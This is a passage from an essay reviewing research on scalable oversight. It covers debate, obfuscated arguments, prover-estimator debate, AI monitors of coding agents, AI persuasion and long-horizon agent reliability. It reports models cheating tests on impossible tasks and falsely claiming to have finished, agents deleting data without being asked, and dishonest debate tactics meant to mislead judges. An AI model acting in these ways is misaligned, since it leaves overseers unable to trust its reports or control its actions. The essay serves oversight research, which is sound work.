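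*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found better results on a legal task that is already divided into separate checks. A court can issue a default judgment when one side fails to respond, but a reviewer first has to check whether the case meets several requirements. The AI did better than unaided people on every requirement. With its recommendations, people matched or outperformed the AI on most of them.

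The reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes but followed some of them, and its correct advice helped them more than its errors hurt them. This supports premise 3 for work that can be judged against a clear standard. Reviewers can check a case against a list of requirements, but the council has no agreed list for deciding whether a thirty-year plan is sound.

### Delegating subtasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tests splitting most directly. It compared GPT-5-mini with over 420 people, none recruited for expertise, on 1,886 items from nine existing tests. The items covered expert knowledge, factual questions, long texts and detecting deception.

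The researchers first combined human and AI judgements according to how confident each was. On the 952 items used to test this, the AI alone scored 68.9%, a majority vote of people 49.9%, and the best combination 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 percentage points was far too small to distinguish from chance in this study. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so even perfect knowledge of whom to trust would have added just 8.9 points to the AI's score. The AI's confidence also did little to identify those items, because it was similar for right and wrong answers. On deception, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

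In a second part, the researchers took the items on which the AI was least confident and had it split each one into subtasks, nearly nine on average. GPT-5-mini answered all the subtasks. People also answered those where its stated confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers to each item's subtasks into a final answer. The table shows how many final answers were correct, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The two human columns use a majority vote.

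| Kind of item | Items | People without help | People given subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Long texts | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Varied reasoning problems | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Extremely hard academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Splitting questions into subtasks produced fewer correct answers than giving people the whole question. Counting each person separately instead of taking a majority gives the same result, with 26.3% correct when people worked on subtasks and 28.4% when they had no help. Subtask delegation improved accuracy only for some kinds of item, each a very small group, although the researchers write in their introduction that it improved accuracy on these items.

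People also contributed little to the gain on long texts. The AI sent them only 0.5% of those subtasks, and the result matches the score the AI got alone. The factual questions are better evidence for the argument, because people received nearly half of the subtasks and the final answers were correct more often than when people or the AI worked alone. But the lead over people without help was only two questions out of twenty.

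The AI split the deception items by subject. It turned a conversation about gardening, for example, into subtasks about gardening, and none of them was about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People could have answered every subtask correctly without considering that question. When the deception items are excluded, people given subtasks got 36 of 105 right, and people without help got 34.

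In this experiment, the AI split the questions and combined the answers, while people answered some of the pieces, which reverses the roles in iterated amplification. The failure on deception is therefore evidence against letting this AI choose the pieces, but it does not show how well people would have chosen them. The AI, GPT-5-mini, is a small model by current standards, and the researchers tried only one method of splitting.

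Other participants saw the AI's two most likely answers to the same uncertain items, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from accepting good suggestions. People improved by 17.4 points on items the AI answered correctly and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. They tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text. They did harm when people used them as a shortcut on tedious work.

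Experts might do better than these participants, particularly on the science questions. But an expert in one field may be unable to judge an answer that depends on several. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes asking specialists only to rule out options, as when a cardiologist says a patient's illness has nothing to do with the heart. With enough of these partial judgements, researchers can estimate how often an AI is right without knowing the correct answers. A council could use the estimate to decide how far to trust the AI on average, but a particular water plan could still be a mistake even if a hydrologist and an accountant each found no reason to reject it.

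### Finding the decisions worth checking

When an AI does a long piece of work, people first have to find the decisions in it that deserve their attention, and they often rely on shortcuts to do so. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies it reviews found that people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy.

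Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark that includes code for which the developers' second assumption is false. They made 500 changes that altered what software did but left all its existing tests passing. One change made a program that had given credit only for exact answers also give credit for similar ones, which changed the meaning of its scores.

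Another part of the benchmark uses 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. In many of them, the user later objected to something the agent had decided on its own, such as deleting saved data while cleaning up. An AI monitor reads the record up to just before the objection and has to identify the decision the user needed to verify, along with the evidence for it. A council would need a similar warning if, for example, an AI analysing rainfall dropped several of the driest years because their records were incomplete.

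Sun and colleagues tested eight AI models as monitors. People reviewed the benchmark's reference answers, but the main experiments did not measure whether the monitors' warnings improved anyone's decisions. Organising the record into linked groups of actions and evidence helped most monitors. Even then, the best score for identifying the decisions that users needed to verify was only 0.52 out of 1.

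## Where splitting and recombining go wrong

Better monitors would help people find the decisions that most need checking. But an argument can contain an error that nobody knows how to find, and a recommendation can be wrong even if every piece of work behind it is correct.

### Errors that nobody can locate

Debate relies on the opposing AI to lead the judge to the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what can happen when the opponent doesn't know where the mistake is. In the trials, human debaters argued about physics problems before a human judge. The researchers found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them. One tactic was to say something ambiguous and later choose the most convenient meaning, so the new rules let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who hadn't seen the later rounds.

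Researchers studying debate found no fix for *obfuscated arguments*. These are arguments with many steps, a few of which are wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test quickly shows it is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too much computation. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime can divide the possible values of its smallest factor into two ranges and claim that neither contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning where the factor is. After twenty rounds of halving every range, there are about a million ranges, and all but one of the claims are true.

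Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn that failing to find a factor proves very little. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. A debater builds one by picking a related claim that has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is false. The debater then asserts that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each assertion in the same way. Every round adds more claims without making the error easier to find. As far as the researchers could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

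Checking a sample of the steps hardly helps when a single error can make the argument fail. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which may be wrong, and the council checks 50 at random. If there is an error, the council has a 5% chance of finding it. If the council initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or flawed, finding no error should raise its confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to only 51%. Sampling works much better for an argument that fails only if at least 100 of its 1,000 steps are wrong. If that argument is flawed, 30 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one error.

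Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believed that many important decisions depend on arguments of neither kind. For example, an experienced hydrologist may be right to be 90% confident that an aquifer is running low but unable to write out an argument that a councillor could check step by step. Much of that confidence may come from having seen many similar aquifers.

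A reader of their post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so each could search the other's for mistakes. This works if the arguments are short enough. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, an argument that a person could judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even if the AI's own calculation is short.

### Debating without having to find the error

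Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to locate the error. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely the answer "yes" is to be correct.
2. Alice splits the question into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives a probability that each claim is true.
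4. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for that claim, and so on, until they reach a claim that a human judge can settle.

Alice scores some points at the start if her answer fits Bob's first estimate. After that, she gains points when Bob's estimates differ from his later ones, or from the final human judgement, in the direction she predicted, and loses points when they differ in the other direction.

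Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still give the conclusion no chance, because he is sure that one of the ten is false. If Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time. On average she gains nothing, so she no longer benefits from hiding the error, even from herself.

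The main theorem has two parts. If Alice is honest, her argument is *stable* and she can answer every question in it, she scores well however Bob plays. If she is dishonest, some version of Bob can keep her average score close to what her correct answers earn, using about as much computation as she does. This second part holds even for unstable and obfuscated arguments, so the method should not reward a false argument, though it may reject a sound one.

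Stability measures how much an argument can amplify small errors. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each claim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If a recommendation requires twelve claims to be true, *ρ* is 12, because twelve 1% risks can add up to 12%.

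The number of debates needed before training has much effect grows roughly as *ρ* to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, this is 64 for the drug argument and 1,728 for the one that requires all twelve claims. Alice also has to split each question into only a few claims, because in the proof each extra claim multiplies Bob's computation by at least eight. A single split into twelve would multiply it by about 69 billion.

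The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the correct answers, which nobody has in practice. Developers would have to hope that training finds him. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was also wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the six authors later found and fixed the mistake.

Even if training works, the guarantee covers average performance over many questions, not any particular answer. The theorem also assumes that the human judge is right about the claims at the end.

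### Pieces that still need judgement

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, questions whether people can judge all the pieces correctly. In the plan it discusses, AI systems would do the research needed to make their successors safe, and people would rely on an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if no AI sabotages the research.

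Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, even though they find it hard to define exactly what makes the photograph show one. The paper is mainly about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much we can learn about a more capable system from an experiment on a model deliberately built to misbehave. Splitting a safety assessment into smaller questions still leaves some like this. The council would face a similar question in deciding how much it can learn about the next thirty years of rainfall from the last fifty years of records.

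Training can also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in its reports, and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training on the reviewers' feedback then removes 72 of those 80 errors and none of the other 20. The AI now makes only 28 errors, but the reviewers catch only 8 of them, or 29%. The reports are much better, but they still contain all 20 errors that could mislead the council, and the reviewers have more reason to think the work is sound.

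AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers don't know to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. They also cite developers' results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

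Scientists have often held mistaken beliefs for decades and then corrected them. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. People can correct their mistakes this way only if they survive them and can try again. A company that wrongly concludes that a dangerous AI is safe may not get a second attempt, and a city that builds the wrong plant cannot cheaply replace it.

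Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting is useful as long as people can judge each piece more easily than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of the research they discuss. To find out, they propose giving non-experts questions that only an expert can judge, and measuring whether splitting the questions brings the non-experts' answers closer to the expert's.

Whether splitting a question into easier pieces helps also depends on how the pieces combine. Suppose the answer about the water plan is right only when all twelve judgements are, and mistakes are independent. People who would judge the whole plan correctly 70% of the time would then need to judge each piece correctly 97% of the time just to do as well. But if five independent pieces of evidence address the same question and people judge each correctly 80% of the time, the majority verdict is right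 94% of the time. Splitting is therefore most useful when a few errors don't change the argument's conclusion, a condition that prover-estimator debate also requires.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

The assumption of independence is often the weakest part of such calculations. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that all provide evidence that an AI is safe but rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Even if each paper's stated uncertainty is correct, the ten together may provide much less assurance than they seem to.

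The effect can be very large. Suppose the council initially thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that its plan is unsafe and would leave the city without enough water in a drought. It then receives ten studies, each with a result that is twice as likely if the plan is safe. If the studies are independent, together they divide those odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds that the plan is unsafe become 1 to 4,096, which is a risk of about 0.02%.

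Now suppose that all ten studies use the same rainfall model, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the studies look as favourable for an unsafe plan as for a safe one. The probability of getting these ten results from an unsafe plan, relative to a safe one, is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024, or about 0.101. The odds that the plan is unsafe are 0.101 to 4, or about 1 to 40. That is a risk of about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times what it would be if the model were certain to be right.

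| Favourable studies | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

Ten more studies based on the same rainfall model would make almost no difference. But if the council tested the model and reduced the chance that it was wrong from 10% to 1%, the original ten studies would leave a risk of 0.3%.

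The size of the effect depends on how the studies fail, and the dangerous errors are those that make every study favour the plan. Suppose that when the model is right, each study favours a safe plan two times in three and an unsafe plan one time in three, but when the model is wrong, each result is a coin toss. Ten favourable results in a row would then suggest that the model was right, and the risk would be about 0.2%.

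AI can introduce many such connections because copies of one model share their training and may make the same mistakes. Human reviewers share biases too. According to Bowkis and colleagues, findings can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent, and a single development can undermine many findings at once. For example, if a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable.

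One remedy they mention is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which findings depend on which assumptions, with probabilities attached. A network would have shown the council that all ten studies rely on the same rainfall model. However, someone has to think of a dependency before they can add it to the diagram.

The council could instead ask an AI to select a few key studies, which would be easier to combine, but it would have to trust the AI's selection. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an AI produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. A second AI would try to predict the original research's conclusions from the new studies alone, and the better its predictions, the higher the new studies would score. This would give people much less to read. But if the original studies were all wrong in the same way, the new ones would score well by leading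 to the same wrong conclusions.

### Questions that nobody asked

None of the council's twelve pieces covered whether rising seas could flood the site. If there is a 10% chance of a flood that would make the plant a mistake, a recommendation to build it has at least a 10% chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano encountered a deliberate version of this problem, in which a dishonest debater could make a series of true claims that were misleading as a whole. The honest debater had to choose one claim to dispute, but none of them was wrong. So they added a question to every round, asking which answer the claims supported when taken together. An honest debater in the council's case could then accept all the figures on cost and output, and argue that they don't justify building a plant that may flood. But to answer that question, the judge has to assess the plan as a whole, which splitting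 was meant to make unnecessary.

Prover-estimator debate offers less protection because Alice chooses both the split and the claim to pursue, while Bob only supplies probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the arguments and counterarguments of the original debate. This matters more for a water plan than in mathematics, because nobody has a rule that lists everything a water plan must consider. In mathematics, a fixed rule determines whether a set of claims is enough to establish the answer. If Alice left out one range of possible factors of RSA-2048, the remaining claims would fail that test.

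An omission is often easy to deal with once somebody notices it. The council could ask several people to list the important questions before they see the AI's list. If three people each have an independent 30% chance of missing the decisive question, the chance that all three miss it is under 3%. Three engineers from the same department would probably tend to miss the same questions, so the council would do better to include a fisherman or an insurer.

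### Persuasion is a short task

An AI may also convince people that its pieces are right when they are wrong. Persuading someone in a conversation takes minutes, and the persuader can find out immediately whether it worked. Under premise 1, AI should have its largest lead on tasks like this.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who were skilled at persuasion and had good reason to try hard. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

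All the elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions, were paid for about eight hours of research on them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved participants' ratings compared with the control group, and how many points further AI moved them.

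| Persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The researchers calculated the gap after coaching from the second experiment alone. The same calculation for the first experiment gives a gap of 6.0 points before coaching. The debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

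In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it provides. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg calls this "a concrete mitigation labs and regulators can act on". Even with this limit, AI still moved people almost ten points, as much as the best human group.

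Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants also seemed largely unable to recognize false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong, with a correlation of 0.05. These correlations don't prove that adding claims makes a case more persuasive, but the experiment with shorter, slower messages also suggests that it does.

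Older evidence is less one-sided. In *This House Debates AI*, independent raters judged the open model Llama 3.1 405B the winner in 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. The result may be closer because the model was weaker, or because choosing the winner of a debate is different from changing one's own mind.

The persuasion also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had disappeared too. A council could let the persuasion fade before voting, but it might also forget the sound reasons it had heard.

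These participants were giving opinions on policy, usually with little at stake, and nobody argued the other side. People checking an electricity meter or a calculation have firmer evidence, so the results are most relevant to pieces that people can't test, such as the forecast of water demand, where a councillor may have little to go on apart from the AI's case. In a debate, an opposing AI can be equally persuasive, and the earlier finding that more persuasive debaters improved judges' accuracy gives some reason for hope, but there is no opponent when a single AI makes the case for every piece.

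Even with an honest AI, the amount of material is a problem. In the experiments, AI without a speed limit made about 37 factual claims per conversation. If the council had one such conversation about each of its twelve pieces, it would hear about 444 claims, and checking them at five minutes each would take 37 hours. With the limits on speed and length, AI made about 12 claims per conversation, so checking the claims from all twelve conversations would take about 12 hours.

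### What more checking can repair

More checking can fix a failure if there is something specific to check and a reliable way to check it. Otherwise, someone has to judge how the pieces relate to the decision as a whole.

| Failure | What more checking can repair | What needs better judgement of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated arguments | Errors in arguments that are short, or that fail only if many steps are wrong | Whether to rely on a long argument that a single error would ruin |
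| Fuzzy pieces | Mistakes that another expert would recognise | How relevant each piece is to the decision |
| Correlated evidence | Shared assumptions that people have identified and can test | Which findings might all fail together |
| Omitted pieces | A missing question, once someone has asked it | Whether anything important is missing |
| Persuasion | False or unsupported claims | How strong a case the true claims make |

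The repairs in the middle column depend mainly on premise 3, about reliable checking, and should become easier as AI gets better at finding evidence and testing claims. The judgements in the last column fall mostly under premise 4, about choosing and combining the pieces. If the council already has ten studies based on the same rainfall model, it would learn very little from an eleventh, and probably more from asking someone outside the project what could make all ten wrong.

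## Whether AI can join short tasks into long ones

Most failures that more checking can't fix concern premise 4, choosing the right pieces and combining the answers. People can check an answer piece by piece only if the question splits into short checkable pieces, and then short-horizon AIs can work through those pieces too. This suggests that splitting a long question gives people an advantage over AI only if they are better at deciding how to split it or at working out what the answers add up to.

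The dilemma is about ability. The council may still want people to check some pieces, because people are unlikely to make the same mistakes as the AI. But being able to split the question wouldn't show that the council's judgement is better than the AI's.

The dilemma would be weaker if AI could do each piece but failed when it had to do many in a row, since a person could then coordinate the work. Whether this is true of AI depends on why it fails at longer tasks.

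### A constant risk of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation. For every minute that a person would need for a task, an AI has the same small chance of making a mistake that ruins the attempt. The chance of success then falls exponentially with the length of the task, just as the chance that a radioactive atom is still intact falls with time:

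*P*(success) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the AI's 50% horizon, which Ord calls its half-life. An AI that completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time. So an AI that can do each day's work separately may still be unable to do both days' work in a row.

The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two parameters. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that the agents of the time rarely recovered from mistakes.

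If he is right, checks between subtasks can greatly reduce the work needed. Suppose an AI with a half-life of 16 hours attempts a 64-hour task and nobody checks the work until the end. It succeeds one time in 16, so one success takes an average of 16 attempts, or 1,024 hours' worth of work. If a reliable check follows every 16 hours' worth and the AI repeats any stage that fails, each stage takes two attempts on average and the whole task takes 128 hours' worth. Even if the check missed one failed stage in ten, the finished work would be right 68% of the time. The AI can complete the task this way without getting better at long tasks, because the checks determine after each stage whether it should go on.

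### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

For Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the model predicts an 80% horizon of just over 5 hours, but the published figures are 3 hours 6 minutes and, according to Naam, 4 hours. Since 16 hours is a lower bound, the gap could be larger. For example, a 50% horizon of 24 hours would give a prediction of almost 8 hours. But the plausible range for the 50% horizon also extends down to 8.5 hours, which would give a prediction of 2 hours 44 minutes, so the results for this one AI can't refute the model.

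But earlier AIs show the same pattern. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant risk would make them about three times shorter. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his hypothesis was probably wrong. Gus Hamilton's analysis had persuaded him that the risk per minute falls as a task goes on. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which replaces *t*/*h* in the formula with (*t*/*h*) to the power *k*. The risk is constant if *k* is 1 and falls over time if *k* is lower. He estimated a *k* of about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

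The table shows what these values would mean for three workers who all have a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Length of task | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | Typical AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

This would support premise 1, since people would keep a lead on the longest tasks even after AI had matched them at 16 hours. But Ord had already pointed out that the human curve may be misleading, because it combines people of different abilities. Attempts that survive for many hours come mostly from the most capable people, so the risk of failure appears to fall over time even if it is constant for each person.

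Tasks of unequal difficulty have the same effect on the AI curves. Suppose an AI has a half-life of 4 hours on half of all tasks and 64 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 73% on 4-hour tasks, 45% on 16-hour tasks and 25% on 64-hour tasks. A single constant risk that gave 73% at 4 hours would give less than 1% at 64 hours. The AI's risk of failure therefore seems to fall as it works, even though it stays constant within each task.

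Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that horizon curves like METR's and Hamilton's cannot show that the risk of failure falls during a task. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If the risk within each task is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. Double successes should be rarer than that if the risk falls and more common if it rises. This assumes, among other things, that longer tasks are not also harder per minute.

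In METR's data, Zhao found no AI whose double successes were clearly rare enough to indicate a falling risk. The five best AIs on METR's original tasks had them often enough to indicate a rising risk. So did nine of the ten best AIs on the newer suite, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people. A rising risk could mean that mistakes build up during a task, or that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Zhao thinks only experiments that vary the length of the same task can settle this. Until then, the curves don't establish that people are better than AI at keeping a long piece of work coherent.

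They also provide little information about high reliability. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon would be 14 minutes with a constant risk of failure, about 10 minutes on the METR curve worked out earlier, and 50 seconds on a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

### Halving the errors doubles the length

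Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, applied the same reasoning to steps instead of minutes. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the AI can't correct mistakes, the longest task it completes at a success rate *s* has ln *s* / ln *p* steps. A 1% error rate gives a 50% horizon of 69 steps, as in the earlier example of agents that get stuck. An error rate of 0.5% gives 138 steps, and 0.25% gives 277. A test of single steps would show accuracy rising from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%, which looks like stagnation, even though the length of task the AI can complete doubles each time.

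To test whether real models behave this way, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the researchers name a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. Most of the models they tested got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of the ordinary models in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

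The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because the conversation grew longer and partly because the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues showed the second effect by inserting wrong totals into the record. The more they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models coped better with long conversations but were still sensitive to past errors. But the versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering stayed as accurate as before, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

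Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Among models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add up 120 numbers at 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 10,000 steps. The researchers stress that doing well on this task is necessary for long real-world work but far from sufficient, since a real agent has many possible actions and often several good plans.

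### A million steps without an error

An AI system can also reduce errors by doing each step several times. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. They sampled answers until one had appeared three more times than any other, and discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. The system made every move correctly.

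Voting is powerful because its benefit compounds as the required lead grows. Suppose a model errs on 1% of moves and always makes the same wrong move when it does. Requiring a three-vote lead then results in a wrong move about once in 970,000 decisions, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. Requiring a four-vote lead raises that chance to 99%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few more votes per step than short ones.

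But the researchers told the model the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. They chose the strategy that models most often suggest on their own, so an AI could probably have supplied it for this famous puzzle. Kar and Kumar (2025) object in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks* that in real work nobody knows beforehand the best places to divide a task.

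Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a much shorter puzzle where some moves don't meet this requirement. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping. The model o4-mini, voting on one move at a time, could solve versions with 143 moves but mostly failed at 168. It made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. If a model is wrong 60% of the time, accepting the first move to lead by three votes gives the right move only 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten lowers that to under 2%, so more voting makes errors more likely.

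Pushkin and Abbé fixed this by splitting the task less finely. They had the model predict eight moves at a time whenever its votes on the next move disagreed, and combined predictions that started from different positions. This helps because a mistake that looks plausible in isolation can cause an obvious problem a few moves later. With this method, o4-mini solved versions with 195 moves. Different models struggled with largely different moves, so using several models might also help. The council faces a similar choice about how finely to divide its question, since someone who sees only the construction bids can't notice that the cheapest one assumes a site that floods.

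### Letting AI divide the work

In the puzzles, people divided the work, but software can also leave this to the AI. A *harness*, or scaffold, is the program around a model that gives it tools, stores its notes and decides when to call it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, built one that repeats three steps:

1. A manager compares the original goal with a record of what is done, and writes instructions for one subtask, including how to tell whether it has succeeded.
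2. An executor with no memory of earlier rounds carries out the subtask.
3. An auditor, which can look at the files and screen but can't change them, reports what the executor really achieved.

The manager never sees the files itself. It marks a requirement complete only if the auditor's evidence supports this, whatever the executor claims. All three roles use the same model, so the gains come from how the work is organised.

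| Model and type of task | Usual harness | With manager and auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, work across several programs | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, command-line tasks | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, desktop tasks | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, some of the desktop tasks | 20.0% | 34.3% |

The manager does the job that premise 4 reserves for people, at least for tasks whose results an auditor can inspect. It is still far from reliable. Qwen went from completing 3 of the 108 desktop tasks to completing 9. Inspecting results this way also wouldn't work for a water demand forecast.

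### Comparing a task with its stages

An AI may fail at a long task only because the task has many steps, or also because its earlier work made later steps harder. In *Benchmarking the Residual* (July 2026), Peng, Lyu and colleagues proposed a way to tell these causes apart. The tester divides a task into stages and runs the AI on each one from a prepared checkpoint, with all earlier stages completed correctly. The tester then multiplies the success rates to predict how often the AI will complete the whole task, and compares this with how often it succeeds when it does every stage in a single run. The model, tools and other conditions must be the same in both tests, and the tester must choose the stages before seeing the results.

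Suppose an agent makes each of four repairs correctly 80% of the time when it starts from a clean checkpoint. Its predicted chance of making all four correctly is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If it completes all four in one run 41% of the time, the full run is harder only because it has more steps. If it does so only 10% of the time, something about working through them in one run is hurting it. Peng and colleagues summarise the difference as the *horizon residual*, the natural logarithm of predicted success divided by actual success, which is 1.41 in the 10% case. A negative residual would mean that the agent does better in the full run than predicted, perhaps because it fixes its earlier mistakes.

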